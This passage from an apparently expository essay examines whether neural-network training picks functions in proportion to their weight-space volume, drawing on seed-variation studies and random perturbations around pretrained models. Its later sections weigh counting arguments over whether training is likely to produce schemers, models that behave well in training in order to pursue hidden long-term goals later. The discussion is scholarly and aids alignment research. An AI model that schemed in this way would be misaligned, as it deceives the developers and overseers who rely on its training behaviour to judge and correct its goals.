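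Either source of randomness seems to be enough to cause most of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the final loss for models with 300 million weights, based on five runs per case. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources contributed independently, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the pattern fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that changing a single weight early in training can make two runs diverge.

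Average scores tend to vary less than scores on particular skills. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion weights each had average benchmark scores between 54.0 and 54.5, while their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much larger differences on some benchmarks among models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied.

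Two models with the same score can also disagree on individual questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned models that were both right 60% of the time but gave the same answer only 20% of the time, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy.

Sometimes the path affects how a network computes a function but not which function it computes, and such differences don't affect function volume. *Same features, different encodings*, by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi, Stapleton and their co-workers, compares networks that learned three simple tasks through grokking with networks that learned them through steady improvement. Both learned the same features, but the efficiency with which they encoded them could differ by up to a factor of ten.

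None of these studies compares the variation between seeds with volume. The right comparison is unclear, because P_B covers only functions that fit the training data perfectly, and no language model predicts every next word correctly. We would have to count all parameter settings with loss below some threshold, or weight each setting according to its loss, and the volumes would depend on that choice.

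### Volume around pretrained weights

Pretraining raises another problem, because fine-tuning doesn't start from random weights. When the fine-tuning described above began, only about 2,300 of BERT's roughly 110 million weights were random, all of them in the new final layer. If we measured volume by this starting distribution, we would count only networks whose other weights exactly match those of pretrained BERT. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so practically every network it produces would have zero volume.

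The distribution from which BERT's weights were originally drawn is no better, because it would give a function the same volume with or without pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture but generalised differently after fine-tuning on the same task, so pretraining clearly matters.

Developers normally fine-tune one pretrained network many times instead of drawing a new one for each run, so weights near that network matter much more than equally good weights elsewhere. A Bayesian might treat the posterior after pretraining as the prior for fine-tuning, but it is more practical to measure volume in a cloud of random changes around the pretrained weights. The researcher has to choose the cloud's width. If it is too narrow, all the networks in it behave like the original, and if it is too wide, most of them no longer work.

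Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, sampled such clouds around language models. They added an independent random number to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and measured the solution density

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights, ε for the random change and s for the score on a task. The density δ(m) is the probability that a random change raises the score by at least m. For example, if 30 out of 1,000 changed models scored at least five percentage points higher, δ(0.05) would be 0.03.

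The density rose steadily with size in a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Changes that helped most on one task often hurt on others, so the improved models were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola then built a training method from random guessing. It makes several thousand randomly changed copies of the model, keeps the 50 that do best on the training examples and takes a majority vote of their answers. With the same amount of training computation, it matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on most tasks. The comparison somewhat favoured guessing, because the reinforcement-learning models answered each question only once, and taking a majority vote improved their results too.

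Some of the gains were superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, guessing brought a model with 3 billion weights to 86.7% accuracy. About 12 percentage points of the gain came from questions the original model had got wrong, and about 19 came from answers that had been right but in the wrong format.

Guessing from scratch scored close to zero at every model size, so this success depends on pretraining. A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that the variety of the pretraining data matters too. They trained a simple network to continue curves, then tested how random changes to it affected its continuation of a straight line. Without pretraining, small changes barely affected the network's predictions. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, different changes gave many different continuations, some of them close to the line. After pretraining on straight lines alone,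 the network already continued the line almost perfectly, and the changes didn't help.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, suggest why useful changes are so common. They compared ordinary fine-tuning methods with one that only adds a fixed list of numbers to each layer's output, whatever the input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this method raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA, a widely used method with far more adjustable numbers, reached 74.5%. Fine-tuning must therefore have mostly brought out ability that the models already had.

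Gan and Isola found that random guessing near pretrained weights didn't improve a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 0.1 billion weights, and only slightly improved a model with 0.5 billion. Direct sampling can't measure the volume of good solutions when they are too rare to turn up in the sample. This doesn't count against the assumption, which compares only functions that already fit the data.

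These experiments show that good solutions take up a measurable part of the space around large pretrained models, but not that fine-tuning finds each solution in proportion to its volume. Testing that would require fine-tuning the same model many times and comparing the resulting functions with those produced by random weight changes that fit the same examples. Until somebody does this, the close agreement on handwritten digits is weak evidence about fine-tuned language models.

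### The argument that most fitting models are deceptive

Some alignment researchers reason from the number of possible models to the chance that training will produce a dangerous one. They worry about schemers, also called deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training only because doing so helps them pursue a different goal later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives a subjective probability of about 25% that using ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme would produce a schemer.

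A simple version of the counting argument has five steps:

1. Several kinds of model can do equally well in training, so their training results don't distinguish them.
2. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help with nearly all of them.
3. There are therefore more schemers than other models among those that fit the training data.
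4. Training finds each kind of model roughly in proportion to how many models of that kind there are.
5. Training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument more convincing. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a reason why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Hubinger illustrates the count with three people who all follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Luther because he wants to learn what it says and do it, and Pascal because he is afraid of hell. There is only one way to be Christ and several ways to be Luther, but Pascal could care about anything. The corresponding models have, respectively, the right goal, a goal that points to what the developers want, and an arbitrary long-term goal.

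Hubinger uses this count for the case of low path dependence and restates it in terms of simplicity. All three models need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ in how much information it takes to specify their goals. If the developers' goal is complex, specifying an arbitrary simple goal takes less information. The schemer is at a disadvantage in speed, because it has to work out what the developers want while it is being used.

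### Counting functions or weighing them

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises its training data can do almost anything on new inputs. Far more functions therefore memorise the data than generalise from it.

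Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 10^8 possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Among all functions that fit the training problems, roughly one in 10^185,000,000 gets more than half of the remaining problems right. If training picked uniformly at random among the functions that fit, the network would almost certainly not have learned to add, but networks do generalise on this task.

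Belrose and Pope blame the mistake on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. An earlier draft said that the mistake in both counting arguments is to count functions instead of weight settings, which is closer to an explanation in terms of function volume.

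Hubinger accepted that counting functions doesn't work, but denied having counted them. Suppose the data lie on a straight line. The argument for memorisation wrongly assumes that there is only one way to compute the line. Many programs compute it, because a short program leaves more room for bits that have no effect. If we count programs instead of functions, those that compute the line can outnumber those that memorise the data. Hubinger said that the counting arguments for deception had always been about programs or weight settings.

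A critic objected that counting a single Christ makes no sense for weight settings, since a huge number of settings implement even one function. Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level explanation, and that the actual argument uses whatever realistic prior we can reason about, such as one that favours small circuits or fast programs. These priors are stand-ins for function volume, and nobody has shown that they match function volumes in large networks well enough for this purpose.

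A simplified calculation shows what the weighted argument depends on. Suppose each bit of information needed to specify a model halves its volume. Let a be the number of bits that specify the developers' goal. Let c be the number of extra bits that every schemer needs, for example to connect its own goal to its reasoning about training. A schemer with goal g then needs c + ℓ(g) bits, where ℓ(g) is the length of the description of g. Adding up all schemers gives

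(volume of schemers) / (volume of models with the developers' goal) = 2^(a − c) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(g))

If no goal's description is the beginning of another's, the sum can't exceed 1 however many goals there are, so the result depends mainly on a and c. If a is 200 and c is 150, schemers can have up to 2^50 (about 10^15) times as much volume. If c is 250 instead, they can have at most about 10^−15 times as much.

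Hubinger expects c to be small, because turning an existing goal into a long-term one seems a simple change, and expects a to grow with the complexity of what the developers want. Belrose and Pope point out that networks favour smooth functions, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. If the bias is towards smooth functions instead of short programs, c would be large. The same disagreement about the bias arises for small networks.

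### The step from volume to training

Knowing the correct volumes would settle only the third step, whether schemers outweigh other models among those that fit the data. The fourth step still requires the probability that an optimiser finds a model to match volume closely enough for whole classes of models. Agreement on the most common functions isn't enough, because many rare functions can together outweigh a common one.

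The more volume schemers have relative to other models, the less closely basin volume has to match the optimiser's probabilities. If schemers had 10^15 times the volume of other models, they would be unlikely only if the optimiser favoured the others by more than that factor. If the ratio were ten to one, moderate biases like those seen in the experiments with noisy labels could make the other models more likely. Experiments on small networks can't show which case is more realistic, because they don't involve models with long-term goals.

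Measuring volume at least answers one objection to counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the counting argument to Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's end points at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole disc. "A random chord" is therefore ambiguous until we specify how to draw it. "A random model that fits the data" is just as ambiguous, but the initialisation distribution makes it precise by specifying how to draw the weights.

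Even a precisely defined way of sampling models can be the wrong one. In the comments on the same post, its author applies the argument to animals. Most DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse might produce something without legs, but evolution often produces legs because it doesn't sample sequences at random. The counterpart in machine learning is an optimiser whose biases outweigh the differences in volume.

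Large models also go through pretraining and several stages of fine-tuning, so the relevant volumes may be those around the weights that earlier training produced. Even a very large number of schemers elsewhere in weight space would matter little if training almost never went there. But if arbitrary goals were already common near the pretrained weights, fine-tuning might easily find one.

Nobody has measured the volume of schemers or of well-behaved models, either across the whole space or around pretrained weights. Researchers could sample random changes to the weights, as Gan and Isola did, but a schemer behaves like the other models in training, so they would need some other test to recognise one. A class with a small share of the volume could also be missing from any feasible sample, and that is when a reliable link between volume and optimiser probability would be most useful.

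If path dependence is high, the case for expecting schemers doesn't rely on volume. Hubinger argues that training improves a model's knowledge of the world faster than it corrects the model's goals. Once the model understands how training works, gradient descent could correct its goals in many small steps. Or it could make the existing goals long-term, so that the model does well in training in order to pursue them later. Hubinger thinks the second route is shorter and improves performance faster. Testing this argument would require tracking what models learn and in what order.
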